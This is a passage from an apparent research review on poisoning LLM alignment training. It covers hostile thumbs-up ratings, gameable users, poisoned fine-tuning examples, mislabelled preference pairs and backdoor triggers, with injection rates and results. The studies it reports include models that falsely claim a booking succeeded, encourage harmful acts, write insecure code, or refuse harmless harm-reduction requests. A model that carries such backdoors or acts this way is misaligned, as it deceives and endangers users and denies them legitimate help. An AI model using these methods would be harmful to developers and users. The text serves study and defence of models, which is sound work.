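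The two kinds of test used different training settings. For free answers, the researchers cut the learning rate to a fifth of the usual value and trained on the data three times instead of once, to keep the model from collapsing under KTO. This raises a doubt about the multiple-choice results, because a model can rank two given statements sensibly even if it no longer writes normal text. TinyMMLU would not resolve this doubt, since it is also a multiple-choice test.

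### Insecure code

Programming was the exception to this weakness. Hilel and colleagues rewarded code that switches off a security check on internet connections, which can let an attacker intercept the data. In the first version, 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 raised the model's preference for the insecure code from 0–3 percent to 53 percent. In the revised version, the flaw appeared in 60 percent of the solutions the model wrote freely.

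This result is the most worrying in the study because the harm appears in text that a user would copy and run. It is also easy to verify because the researchers could search the code for the flaw instead of relying only on a judge's opinion. The likely explanation is that the model has already seen a lot of code with such shortcuts, so the ratings only have to make a familiar pattern more common, whereas an invented animal requires the model to learn something new.

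The first version concludes that a few hundred hostile ratings are enough to change how the model writes code. Its code test does not support that figure, because the test used 2,000 hostile ratings, or 40 percent of the training set. The test also covered only one flaw, and other kinds of insecure code might be harder to teach.

### A weaker result with DPO

To test whether the problem was specific to KTO, the researchers repeated the basic experiments with DPO, using the same model, data sizes and poisoning ratios. The attack reached only 11 and 5 percent. Before any poisoning, the model scored 5 percent on the main test's multiple-choice scale.

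Hilel and colleagues nevertheless say in their revised abstract that the effects persist under both methods and that the weakness is therefore "not loss-specific". The figures support a narrower claim, that DPO may allow a small effect but the large effects come from KTO. This difference matters for deployed systems because thumbs-up buttons collect the kind of data KTO uses.

The study has other limits, most of which the researchers acknowledge. They poisoned only one model, using a few false claims and one programming flaw. Commercial developers may filter feedback in ways that outsiders cannot see. The researchers did not experiment on a live service, but they informed major providers about the weakness.

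### Harm from honest but manipulable users

Ratings can also corrupt a model when nobody intends harm. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied users who sincerely like answers that are bad for them. They call these users "gameable", meaning a model can win their approval by harmful means.

Language models played the users, holding conversations with Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct and rating its replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs down, then trained Llama on these with KTO. They collected new conversations with the updated model and repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising.

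When every user was gameable, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. A therapy chatbot encouraged users to drink, steal or turn violent if that was what they wanted to hear. A booking assistant claimed that it had made the reservation, even though its booking tool always failed. These behaviours went against the model's earlier safety training.

In the therapy setting, Williams and colleagues then made only some of the users gameable and included a short description of each user in the conversation. Even when only 2 percent were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving the others appropriate advice. In a blog post about the study, they add that the amount of harm to gameable users hardly depended on how many there were. They suggest that the absolute number of such examples matters more than their share, but they did not vary the two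 separately.

The injection rate may differ from 2 percent even if 2 percent of users are gameable, because training used only the top and bottom sixteenths of conversations, or 12.5 percent of the total. If all the conversations with gameable users fell into those groups, they would make up 2/12.5, or 16 percent, of the training examples. The true share could be much lower than this upper limit, but people with extreme reactions may well be overrepresented when a developer trains only on strong ratings.

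The model could also identify gameable users from cues less obvious than a description of gullibility. In a variation with equal numbers of both kinds of user, gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the model learned to use that difference. More of the harm reaches other users when the groups are harder to tell apart. In another variation, the opening messages were identical, so the model could distinguish the groups only by how the conversation went. It behaved harmfully in 75 percent of conversations with gameable users and 20 percent of those with the rest.

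The result works like a backdoor triggered by a type of person. When 2 percent of users were gameable, tests for toxicity and for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) showed no difference from the original model, because the test questions did not resemble conversations with the people at risk.

Mixing in ordinary safety data did little to reduce the harm, even when it made up as much as 75 percent of the training examples, though it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Using another language model to filter out harmful conversations helped in some settings. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the false claims of success, but the model began to talk users out of booking instead. The therapy model became extreme even though the filter removed most of the worst examples. In their post, the researchers suggest that training on mildly harmful answers rated above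 harmless ones taught the model to give more harmful answers.

Feedback training also increased harmful behaviour in Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest of which had 27 billion parameters. A simpler method that imitated only the best-rated conversations gave similar results, though more slowly. But no real people took part, and some settings were artificial, such as one with a booking tool that never works. Williams and colleagues present the study as evidence that such harm can arise in plausible conditions, but they do not estimate how often it occurs.

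Real users sometimes reward bad behaviour. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) includes a case from chat logs in which a user reacted positively after getting past the model's safety training. In *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), developers of chatbots in public use report that people tend to press thumbs up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. OpenAI had already encountered this problem with GPT-4o. The chatbot developers judged a model that predicts these ratings unsuitable as a direct training target and used it only as one of several scores for choosing among answers.

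### Related tests from 2026

No independent replication of *LLM Hypnosis* appears to have come out by December 2026. The closest evidence comes from experiments on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data with no visible connection to that trait. As in *LLM Hypnosis*, the model being trained writes the text, but in these experiments another language model rates it.

Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, had one copy of Qwen 2.5 7B write lists of numbers. A second copy, instructed to love a particular animal, chose between the lists. After DPO on these choices, the first copy's preference for cats in multiple-choice questions was 5.5 points higher than a control model's. When the researchers reversed the labels, it was 7.9 points lower. The effect was weakest for pandas and was not consistent across all animals and methods.

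The reversal is good evidence that the labels caused the change, since the number lists were the same in both cases. It also shows that biased ratings can affect DPO, despite the weak result for *LLM Hypnosis*. But unlike a user with a thumbs-up button, the biased judge labelled every pair and used exact probabilities from a copy of the model being trained.

*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) trained models with 1 and 1.7 billion parameters that wrote only numbers or invented syllables. A judge that preferred one animal scored each text, and the researchers compared the results with training under a judge that preferred a different animal. Of 46 usable combinations of model, judge, text and animals, 17 showed a clear shift towards the judge's animal and one more was borderline.

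The shifts were small. On the researchers' scale, an effect of 0.035 means a difference of about 7 percent in the relative likelihood of the two animals' names, and in several of the successful cases the animal the model chose did not change measurably. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from a different family of models. If the hidden signal depends on a close match between the judge and the trained model, human users are unlikely to send it by accident. They can still do harm more directly, as Hilel and colleagues tested, by approving answers that are plainly false or unsafe.

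## Experiments that poison written answers and preference labels

Unlike users who can only send prompts and rate answers, contributors to open datasets write answers for models to imitate, and hired annotators decide which of two answers is better. In experiments from 2023, 100 poisoned examples made a language model misjudge texts that mentioned a name the attacker had chosen, and mislabelling 0.5 percent of the preference pairs corrupted a reward model. Corrupting the chat model trained with such a reward model required mislabelling about 5 percent of the pairs.

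Ordinary chat users rarely hold these positions. The easiest for an outsider to reach is contributor to public data. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a US intelligence research programme on hidden backdoors, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) call it impractical for any single organisation to vet such data fully.

### One hundred written examples

Wan and colleagues studied poisoned supervised fine-tuning partly because OpenAI used customer prompts and partly because of the growth of academic collections that anyone can submit data to. They trained T5, a family of text models from Google, on one such collection, using versions with 770 million to 11 billion parameters.

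In the main experiment, the models learned ten classification tasks, five on sentiment and five on toxic language, with roughly 500 examples per task. The attacker wanted the models to judge any text that mentioned a famous film character as positive. One hundred poisoned examples made up about 2 percent of the training set. The researchers then inserted the character's name into negative texts from thirteen tasks not used in training.

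With 100 wrongly labelled examples, the 3-billion-parameter model classified 92.8 percent of these negative texts as positive. With correctly labelled examples, the error rate was 55.6 percent for 100 examples, 71.6 percent for 200 and 77.6 percent for 400. Accuracy on ordinary texts did not change, so a standard test would not have detected the attack.

The exact size of the effect is uncertain. In a separate comparison that also used 100 mislabelled examples, the error rate was about 70 percent. The researchers also mention some variation between training runs.

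Wan and colleagues also tried to make the model fail at every kind of task when the name appeared. They trained on 756 tasks and tested on 119 others. In the more effective version of the attack, inserting the name lowered the poisoned models' scores by 39.3 points on average, compared with about 8 points for a clean model. The poisoned answers averaged two characters, compared with 28 for the correct ones. But when they put all 756 poisoned examples into two tasks, the drop was only 10.6 points, so someone who contributed one or two tasks to an open collection would have achieved little.

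Model size had no consistent effect. In the classification experiment, the 3-billion-parameter model was more than twice as vulnerable as the smallest one. In the other experiment, the largest model lost 25.0 points and the smallest lost 36.9.

A user could supply wrongly labelled examples only if the developer trained on users' own answers without reading them. An attack with correctly labelled examples is more realistic, because it can work even if the developer supplies the answers, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. One hundred prompts would have made up 0.8 percent of InstructGPT's supervised training set, and one account could have submitted them all. But OpenAI used only 1,430 customer prompts in that set, so most or all of the attacker's prompts might have been left out.

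Newer models are still vulnerable to poisoned answers. Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, studied an attacker who publishes a benchmark or a training set that raises benchmark scores, so that developers have a reason to use it. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma 3 4B on data that was 2 to 10 percent poisoned. Across 30 combinations of model, task and attack, attack success rates ranged from 82 to 100 percent.

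In one of these tests, training on the poisoned data made the models refuse harmless requests about preventing self-harm and reducing the dangers of drug use. With 266 poisoned examples among 13,300, Qwen refused 91.7 percent of such requests and Gemma refused 99.7 percent. The researchers ran each combination only once. The attacker here publishes data, which a chat account does not let a user do.

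### Mislabelled preference pairs

An annotator who labels preference pairs has less control, because a model writes both answers. Rando and Tramèr tested whether such an annotator could plant a backdoor that makes a chat model comply with any harmful request. They used about 42,500 conversations from a public Anthropic dataset, in which the annotator who wrote each prompt also chose the safer answer. To simulate a hostile annotator, they added a trigger to some of the prompts and swapped the labels on the answers to those prompts.

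The table shows how often the reward model gave the safer answer the higher score. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

| Mislabelled pairs | 7B, no trigger | 7B, with trigger | 13B, no trigger | 13B, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73.1% | 73.3% | 76.6% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% | 75.0% | 45.1% |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% | 75.8% | 42.0% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% | 76.4% | 29.5% |
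| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% | 77.0% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% | 75.2% | 28.4% |

When 0.5 percent of the data was poisoned, or 212 conversations, the trigger made the reward model favour the harmful answer more often than the safe one. The model's accuracy without the trigger stayed the same even with 10 percent poisoned, so ordinary tests would not have detected the problem.

The chat models were harder to corrupt. The researchers used the poisoned reward models to train Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The backdoor appeared in both sizes only when about 5 percent of the data was poisoned, though 3 percent was enough if they doubled the length of reinforcement learning or poisoned only conversations about murder. The backdoor limited to murder worked well on that topic but carried over poorly to others.

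If InstructGPT's 40 or so labelers had each written an equal share of the labeler-written prompts for its reward model, one dishonest contractor could have supplied about 166 of all 33,207 prompts, or 0.5 percent. That share was enough to corrupt a reward model in this experiment, but the chat models required ten times as much.

The attack also assumes that the developer uses the same prompts again in reinforcement learning. InstructGPT used only customers' prompts at that stage, so a trigger planted by a labeler would not have appeared there. A chat user could be in a similar position to the hostile annotator if the service asks users which of two answers is better and trains its reward model on their choices.

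### Why the reward model is easier to corrupt

The reward model learns directly from the false labels. Each mislabelled pair raises the score the model gives harmful answers when the trigger is present, and no correctly labelled pair contains the trigger to offset this. A few hundred consistent examples can therefore have a strong effect.

As in the prompt-only attack, a false reward has no effect on the chat model until the model writes a harmful answer that earns it. Such answers are rare at first because the model has already learned from examples of safe answers. At an injection rate of 0.5 percent, only one prompt in 200 contains the trigger.

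The accuracy figures also hide how weak the false reward is at low rates. At 0.5 percent, the 7B reward model favoured the harmful answer in 57.5 percent of pairs and the safe one in 42.5 percent, a difference of 15 points. At 5 percent, the difference was 43.6 points. If the score gaps were equally large at both rates, the total push towards harmful answers would depend on how many prompts contain the trigger and on this difference:

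push ∝ share of prompts with trigger × (harmful preferred − safe preferred)

By this rough measure, the push is 29 times as strong at 5 percent as at 0.5 percent. The real gap is probably larger, because Rando and Tramèr found that the reward model also became more confident in its false preferences as the poisoning increased. As in the earlier calculation of RLHF's ideal result, the odds of a harmful answer grow exponentially with the error in the score.

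Rando and Tramèr suggest a different explanation, that RLHF may resist poisoning because it already has to cope with annotators who disagree. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the reward model is the part that learns from the labels, and it was easy to corrupt.

RLHF made the backdoor harder to plant, but it also made a successful one more general. When the researchers poisoned 5 or 10 percent of the data, the trigger worked on unfamiliar prompts and topics after reinforcement learning but not after supervised fine-tuning alone.

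### Flipped labels without a trigger

An annotator who cannot edit prompts can still flip labels. In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) flipped labels to make a model write longer answers, which cost more when customers pay by length. Their method, RankPoison, chooses which labels to flip so that the attack harms the model's safety as little as possible.

In one experiment, LLaMA-7B was trained with RLHF on a public safety dataset of about 330,000 preference pairs, with 5 percent of the labels flipped. For comparison, labels were flipped at random among pairs in which annotators had preferred the shorter answer.

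| Training | Average length in tokens | Longer than clean model's answer | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 63.1 | – | 7.4% |
| Random flips | 73.5 | 57.1% | 13.7% |
| RankPoison | 85.6 | 73.1% | 9.9% |

The chosen flips made answers 36 percent longer on average and increased harmful answers less than random flips did. In a similar test, the researchers rewarded exclamation marks, and the share of answers containing them rose from 1.7 to 76.3 percent.

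The reward model changed little, favouring the longer answer in 50.2 percent of pairs, up from 41.5 percent, yet the chat model's answers became much longer. In the jailbreak experiment, by contrast, large changes in the reward model had little effect on the chat model at low rates. A likely reason is that any model can easily write a longer answer, and without a trigger it can do so for every prompt. Harmful answers to prompts with the trigger were much rarer.

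The method worked less well as a backdoor, where the researchers tried to make answers longer only when the question contained a common question word. The poisoned model gave a longer answer than the clean model to 70 percent of questions with the word, but also to 54 percent of questions without it. Harmful answers to questions without the word rose from 8.5 to 14.3 percent, an increase that a safety test could have detected.

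Neither a user nor an ordinary contractor could easily carry out this attack. Wang and colleagues assume that the attacker can see the whole dataset and choose which labels to flip, whereas a contractor normally sees only the pairs assigned to them. At a poisoning rate of 1 percent, their method was no longer clearly better than random flips.

In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) found an even larger difference between random and chosen flips. They identified safety-related features inside a reward model and used them to choose which labels to flip. They then trained new reward models, based on the 1- and 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2, on about 102,000 preference pairs.

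| Flipped labels | 1B safety score, random | 1B safety score, chosen | 3B safety score, random | 3B safety score, chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92.3 | 92.3 | 94.9 | 94.9 |
| 0.5% | 93.2 | 83.1 | 94.7 | 86.9 |
| 1% | 91.9 | 79.7 | 94.5 | 84.2 |
| 2.5% | 92.0 | 78.1 | 93.9 | 82.2 |
| 5% | 92.8 | 71.8 | 93.9 | 75.1 |

Random label flips barely affected the safety score, even at 5 percent of pairs. Flipping selected pairs lowered it by 8 to 9 points at 0.5 percent, or about 510 pairs, while the reward models' scores on ordinary chat stayed close to normal. The attacker would need access to the full dataset and a reward model trained on it, so this result applies more to an insider than to a user. Shi and colleagues did not train chat models with these reward models, so it is unclear how much of the damage would reach users.

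Rando and Tramèr corrupted a reward model by poisoning a randomly chosen 0.5 percent of conversations, whereas random flips failed. Their attack worked because every example containing their trigger trained the model toward the same false preference. Without a trigger, when 5 percent of labels are false, the correct labels for the same kind of answer outweigh them 19 to 1.

### Attackers who write the preferred answer

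Some attackers can write the answers in a preference pair as well as label them. *Best-of-Venom* (2024) tested this kind of attack on two public datasets, trying to make a model mention a chosen subject in a positive or negative tone. In the smaller dataset, 2,000 poisoned pairs made up 4.6 percent of the preference data. The attack also poisoned 2.3 percent of the supervised fine-tuning set. According to the abstract, poisoning 1 to 5 percent of a dataset was enough to control the subject and tone.

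The larger dataset was built from the votes of an online community. Anyone who can post and vote there could try to influence such data without having access to the developer or working as an annotator. An account on the chatbot would not help, because the attacker has to supply finished answers to the dataset.

In *POISONBENCH*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025) compared 22 open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, all trained with DPO. In one test, 3 percent of the training pairs contained a trigger and a preferred answer that mentioned a particular company, politician or political topic. The researchers measured how much more often than a clean model the poisoned model mentioned that subject when the trigger was present.

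Averaged over four subjects, the increase ranged from 0.7 points in Yi-1.5-9B to 81.9 points in Qwen-1.5-14B. It could also vary widely between subjects within one model. In Llama-3-8B, mentions of a car brand rose by 5.6 points and mentions of a politician by 86.1 points. Larger models were more vulnerable in some model families and less vulnerable in others.

In another test, Fu and colleagues swapped labels in 5 percent of the pairs to make answers worse when the trigger was present. A reward model's score for helpfulness fell by 21 to 58 points, but its score for honesty fell by less than 12. In both tests, most poisoned models behaved almost exactly like clean ones when the trigger was absent. These attackers can edit prompts as well as answers or labels, so they resemble dataset contributors rather than users.

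A backdoor can also respond to cues that were never in the poisoned data. Fu and colleagues used the stated year as the trigger and poisoned examples for two consecutive years. Llama-3-8B's helpfulness score was about 63 for earlier years, 27 for the poisoned years, and 28 and 32 for the next two years, which did not appear in training. A developer who found and removed the original cues could therefore still miss others that trigger the same behaviour.

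#### What a log-linear effect means

Fu and colleagues varied the injection rate from 0.01 to 5 percent and concluded that its effect is roughly log-linear. This means that the logarithm of the frequency f with which the model mentions the subject rises in a straight line with the injection rate r. For Llama-3-8B and the car brand, they give:

log f = 143.37 r − 7.41

They interpret the relationship as evidence that even a very small amount of poison can have a large effect, but the formula suggests nearly the opposite for this model. It gives a frequency of 0.06 percent without poison, 0.25 percent at 1 percent poison, 4.5 percent at 3 percent, and 79 percent at 5 percent. Although 1 percent poison quadruples the mentions, a user would hardly notice.

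The formula is also only approximate. For Qwen-1.5-14B and the same brand, it predicts mentions in about 6 percent of answers at 3 percent poison, while the main test found an increase of 65 percentage points. For Llama-3-8B and the politician, it predicts an impossible 189 percent. The experiment supports a sharp rise in the effect as poisoning increases, but these formulas cannot reliably predict the size of the effect at a given rate.

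### Is DPO more exposed than RLHF?

Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) argue in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?* that DPO is more vulnerable to poisoning than RLHF with a reward model. They report that poisoning 0.5 percent of the data was enough to create a jailbreak backdoor with DPO, while RLHF required at least 4 percent.

They used the same Anthropic dataset as Rando and Tramèr and also added a trigger and swapped labels. In some runs they poisoned random pairs. In others they selected the most influential pairs, using a copy of the target model that they had already trained on clean data. GPT-4 then rated the harmfulness of the answers from 1 to 5. These are the ratings for Llama-2-7B after two and five passes through the data:

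| Injection rate | Random, 2 passes | Selected, 2 passes | Random, 5 passes | Selected, 5 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.99 | 1.79 | 2.30 | 2.28 |
| 0.5% | 1.99 | 2.09 | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 1.98 | 2.50 | 2.20 | 3.46 |
| 4% | 2.45 | 4.18 | 3.43 | 4.24 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 3.98 | 2.93 | 4.32 |

After five passes over the training data, poisoning a selected 0.5 percent of pairs did about as much harm as poisoning a random 4 percent. After two passes, poisoning the same selected pairs had almost no effect. On Mistral-7B, poisoning 0.5 percent also had a much weaker effect than poisoning 1 percent. The 0.5 percent result therefore depends on the model and on long training as well as on DPO.

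Pathmanathan and colleagues found that DPO was no more vulnerable than RLHF when the attacker added a trigger to randomly chosen preference pairs. Attacks on both methods succeeded once about 4 to 5 percent of the pairs were poisoned. Without a trigger, DPO was much harder to poison, and even an attacker who selected the pairs had to flip about 25 percent of the labels.

DPO gives more weight to pairs that the model ranks opposite to their labels, which helps explain why selection is so effective. If the model ranks a pair opposite to its label by a margin of 3 in β · d, the pair gets 95 percent of the maximum weight. If the model's ranking matches the label by the same margin, the pair gets 5 percent. A false label on a pair that the model would rank correctly can therefore get about 20 times the weight of a correct label that the model's ranking already matches.

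In RLHF, the preference labels train a reward model, which is then used to train the language model. This extra step may weaken this effect. Rando and Tramèr found that choosing the most harmful conversations did little to help their attack on RLHF, which fits this explanation. But Wang and colleagues made RLHF poisoning more effective by choosing which labels to flip, so a reward model is not a general defence against selection.

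An ordinary user or annotator could not easily select pairs this way, because doing so requires the whole dataset and a close copy of the target model. A different model might not be a good substitute. Of the 0.5 percent of pairs most influential for each model, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B had 22 percent in common, while Llama-2-7B shared almost none with either.

DPO can also resist large amounts of poison. In October 2026, Wu and colleagues poisoned 10 percent of the preference pairs to make models express a negative view of AI whenever a prompt was about AI. The preferred answers contained that view, and the rejected ones gave similar information without it. The results differed greatly depending on what the researchers measured:

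| Model | Poisoned answer more probable, before | After | New answers with the negative view, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 6.5% | 98.7% | 1% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.3% | 99.6% | 1% | 7% |

Both models learned to rank the poisoned answer above the ordinary one in nearly every training pair, but they seldom expressed the view in the poisoned answers when responding to new prompts. Wu and colleagues suggest this happens because DPO trains the model on the difference between two answers, not on the probability of the preferred answer.

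Suppose the ordinary answer is ten times as probable as the poisoned one before training. If training divides the ordinary answer's probability by 100 and halves the poisoned answer's, the poisoned answer becomes five times as probable as the ordinary one. But the poisoned answer is still less likely to appear than before, and the model will usually write something else. Another possible reason is that the models memorised the training pairs. The researchers measured the learned preference only on those pairs.

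The thumbs-up experiments found a similar gap between ranking statements and writing them, and there too DPO was less effective for the attacker than KTO. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, by Nika, Nöther and colleagues, compares in theory how many poisoned samples an attacker needs to produce a chosen behaviour under RLHF and DPO. Measuring this number on the same model, with equal training and equal access for the attacker, would be a much fairer test than comparing rates from separate studies. For now, the evidence that DPO is more exposed applies mainly to attackers who can select the most influential pairs.

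### Comparing the results

The success measures in the table below are not comparable because some studies score a model's choices between given answers, while others score what it writes. The percentages don't show whether a reward model that makes the wrong choice in 57 percent of pairs is more dangerous than a chat model that gives a biased answer 30 percent of the time, and a harmfulness rating of 3.4 cannot be converted into either percentage.

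The injection rates are not equivalent either. Pathmanathan and colleagues used a copy of the target model to select their 0.5 percent, which required far more knowledge than choosing 5 percent at random, as Rando and Tramèr did. The results from before 2025 show how these attacks work, but the models involved were much weaker than current ones, and none of these studies tested a commercial system.

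| Study | What the attacker controls | Model | Injection rate | Behaviour measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | Whole training examples | T5, 3B | About 2% | Negative texts judged positive, with trigger | 92.8% with wrong labels, 55.6% with correct ones |
| Rando and Tramèr | Prompts and labels | Llama-2 reward model, 7B | 0.5% | Safer answer scored higher, with trigger | Fell from 73.3% to 42.5% |
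| Rando and Tramèr | Prompts and labels | Llama-2 chat models, 7B and 13B | 5% | Harmfulness of answers, with trigger | Backdoor appeared |
| Wang and colleagues | Labels chosen from the whole dataset | LLaMA-7B with RLHF | 5% | Answer longer than the clean model's | 73.1% of prompts |
| Fu and colleagues | Prompts and preferred answers | 22 models with DPO | 3% | Increase in mentions of a chosen subject, with trigger | 0.7 to 81.9 points |
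| Pathmanathan and colleagues | Prompts and labels, selected with a copy of the target model | Llama-2-7B with DPO | 0.5% | GPT-4's harmfulness rating from 1 to 5, with trigger | 3.42 after five passes, 2.26 with random pairs |
| Shi and colleagues | Labels chosen from the whole dataset | Llama 3.2 reward models, 1B and 3B | 0.5% | Score on a safety test | Fell from 92.3 to 83.1 and from 94.9 to 86.9 |
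| Wu and colleagues | Both answers and the label | Pythia-2.8B and Qwen2.5-7B with DPO | 10% | Negative view of AI in new answers about AI | 30% and 7% |

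## Share versus number of poisoned examples, and survival through later training

Most of the injection rates reported so far come from experiments that each used a single training set size. The share and the number of poisoned examples therefore rise together, and the results do not show which one matters. The 1 percent injection rate in Chen and colleagues' experiment amounted to 40 prompts, which would be 0.004 percent of a training set of one million.

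Whether a simple backdoor works depends more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share of the training data. In one set of fine-tuning experiments, roughly the same number worked in training sets of 1,000 and 100,000 examples, so poisoning 1 percent was too little for the smaller set and far more than enough for the larger one. The share still matters for other kinds of harm. A backdoor that works right after poisoning may stop working after the developer trains the model further.

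### A fixed number of documents in pretraining

The main evidence that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, which Alexandra Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute published in October 2025. They pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training text. These documents were meant to create a backdoor that makes the model write gibberish when a trigger appears in its input.

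Larger models were trained on more text, at about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter. The 250 poisoned documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035 percent of the text for the smallest model and 0.00016 percent for the largest. These shares differed by a factor of 22, yet 250 documents produced the backdoor at every model size, while 100 documents did not.

The researchers measured success by how much perplexity rose when the trigger was present. A rise of 50 already means noticeably garbled text, and the successful attacks produced rises of more than 200. In Anthropic's published results, 250 documents affected the smallest model latest and least, with a final rise of about 240, compared with 400 to 500 for the two largest. With 500 documents, the results for the different model sizes were hard to tell apart.

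Larger models may need fewer examples to learn something, which could have masked an effect of dilution. To separate the two effects, Souly and colleagues also trained the 600-million- and 2-billion-parameter models on half and on twice the usual amount of text. The backdoor still appeared after roughly the same number of poisoned documents.

The researchers found the same pattern when they resumed the pretraining of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and planted a backdoor that switches its language from English to German. They varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1 to 5 percent, but success depended mainly on how many the model had seen. The attack needed more poisoned examples, however, when many of them fell into the same batch, the group of examples used for a single update of the model. The researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate updates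 to learn the behaviour.

Producing gibberish and switching languages are simple behaviours. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours, such as writing insecure code. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) likewise treats the result as a reason to take such attacks seriously, but not as proof that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data.

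### The same number in fine-tuning sets of different sizes

The fine-tuning tests in the same study are closer to alignment training. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on harmless instructions mixed with poisoned examples, each pairing a harmful request that contained a trigger with a harmful answer. For every poisoned example, they added a harmful request without the trigger, followed by a refusal. The attacker therefore controls whole examples, as in Wan and colleagues' experiments.

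The researchers varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples and repeated each combination five times. The attack success rate depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and barely changed with a hundredfold increase in clean data. The models still refused harmful requests when the trigger was absent, and they usually refused when the prompt contained a similar phrase instead.

The researchers trained GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. It showed the same pattern but needed more poisoned examples than Llama. They could not determine why, because OpenAI does not publish the details of that service.

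They report the clearest numbers for a second test on GPT-3.5-turbo, in which a backdoor makes the model answer in German. The attack success rate passed 80 percent at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples for training sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. The table converts these counts into injection rates and shows how many poisoned examples a rate of 1 percent would require.

| Training set | 50 poisoned examples | 90 poisoned examples | Number needed for 1% |
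|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5% | 9% | 10 |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 0.9% | 100 |
| 100,000 | 0.05% | 0.09% | 1,000 |

A developer who used 1 percent poisoned examples as the danger threshold would be safe with the smallest set, where 1 percent is 10 examples. With the largest set, the same threshold would allow at least 11 times as many poisoned examples as the attack needed. The result for the largest set is the least certain, because the researchers trained only one or two models for each number of poisoned examples.

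They also searched for a formula that describes these results. With n examples in the training set, of which p are poisoned, they found:

success rate ≈ (2/n)^(0.9^p)

Without poison, the exponent is 1 and the success rate is close to zero. Each poisoned example reduces the exponent by 10 percent of its current value, which moves the success rate towards 100 percent. The size of the training set, n, has little influence, because the number of poisoned examples needed for a given success rate grows only with the logarithm of the logarithm of n. According to the formula, an 80 percent success rate requires about 32 poisoned examples in a set of 1,000 and 37 in a set of 100,000.

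Both figures are below the 50 to 90 examples the researchers observed, perhaps because they rounded the 0.9. The formula is therefore useful for estimating the trend but not exact numbers. Souly and colleagues also warn that other formulas would fit about as well.

The number of poisoned examples needed also depends on the learning rate, an ordinary training setting that determines how strongly each batch changes the model. In sets of 1,000 examples, the attack needed 20 poisoned examples at the highest learning rate and 90 at the lowest to exceed an 80 percent success rate. The learning rate therefore mattered much more than a hundredfold change in the amount of clean data.

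The order of the data mattered too. Poisoned examples placed at the end of training were very effective if there were at least 100 of them and the learning rate stayed constant. They had little effect when the learning rate fell towards zero, as it does in many training runs.

The poisoned models could also lose accuracy on other tasks. On a test of easy science questions, the original Llama scored 95 percent, and a model fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, scored 75 percent. But a model fine-tuned without poison scored only 50 percent, so the narrow training data probably caused the loss. A developer who saw the drop would have had no reason to suspect an attack.

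These experiments covered pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, not whether a fixed number of prompts or ratings is enough in RLHF, DPO or KTO. In *LLM Hypnosis*, more clean data weakened the effect of hostile ratings, but much less than the fall in the injection rate would suggest. *POISONBENCH* reports a log-linear relation between the share of poisoned data and the attack's effect, but does not show whether the same share would have the same effect in a larger dataset.

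### When the share matters

As with the mislabelled preference pairs, clean examples do little to weaken a backdoor if none of them contains the trigger. If the poisoning biases the model on a subject without using a trigger, adding ordinary examples on that subject should weaken the bias, because they train the model against it.

An experiment in *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) fits this explanation. The researchers gave models a hidden liking for a chosen subject and found that success depended on the share of poisoned examples. Poisoning 2,000 of 5,000 examples worked as well as poisoning 4,000 of 10,000. They contrast this with backdoors, which need a near-constant number of poisoned examples. But both datasets were 40 percent poisoned, so the result may not apply at the rates a few users could reach.

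The share is also the natural unit for damage to a model's general quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, pretrained models on partly corrupted text and measured the relative increase in perplexity on clean text. It followed a power law:

relative increase ≈ C · rᵃ

Here r is the injection rate, and C and a depend on the model and on how long it has trained. Halder and colleagues proved that under smooth conditions a should normally be 2, so cutting the injection rate to a tenth would cut the damage to a hundredth. In their experiments a was not a whole number, which they attribute to rare but influential examples in the data. Either way, this kind of damage shrinks as the injection rate falls, and a few hundred poisoned examples in a very large dataset would do almost no damage.

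#### Clean data that strengthens a backdoor

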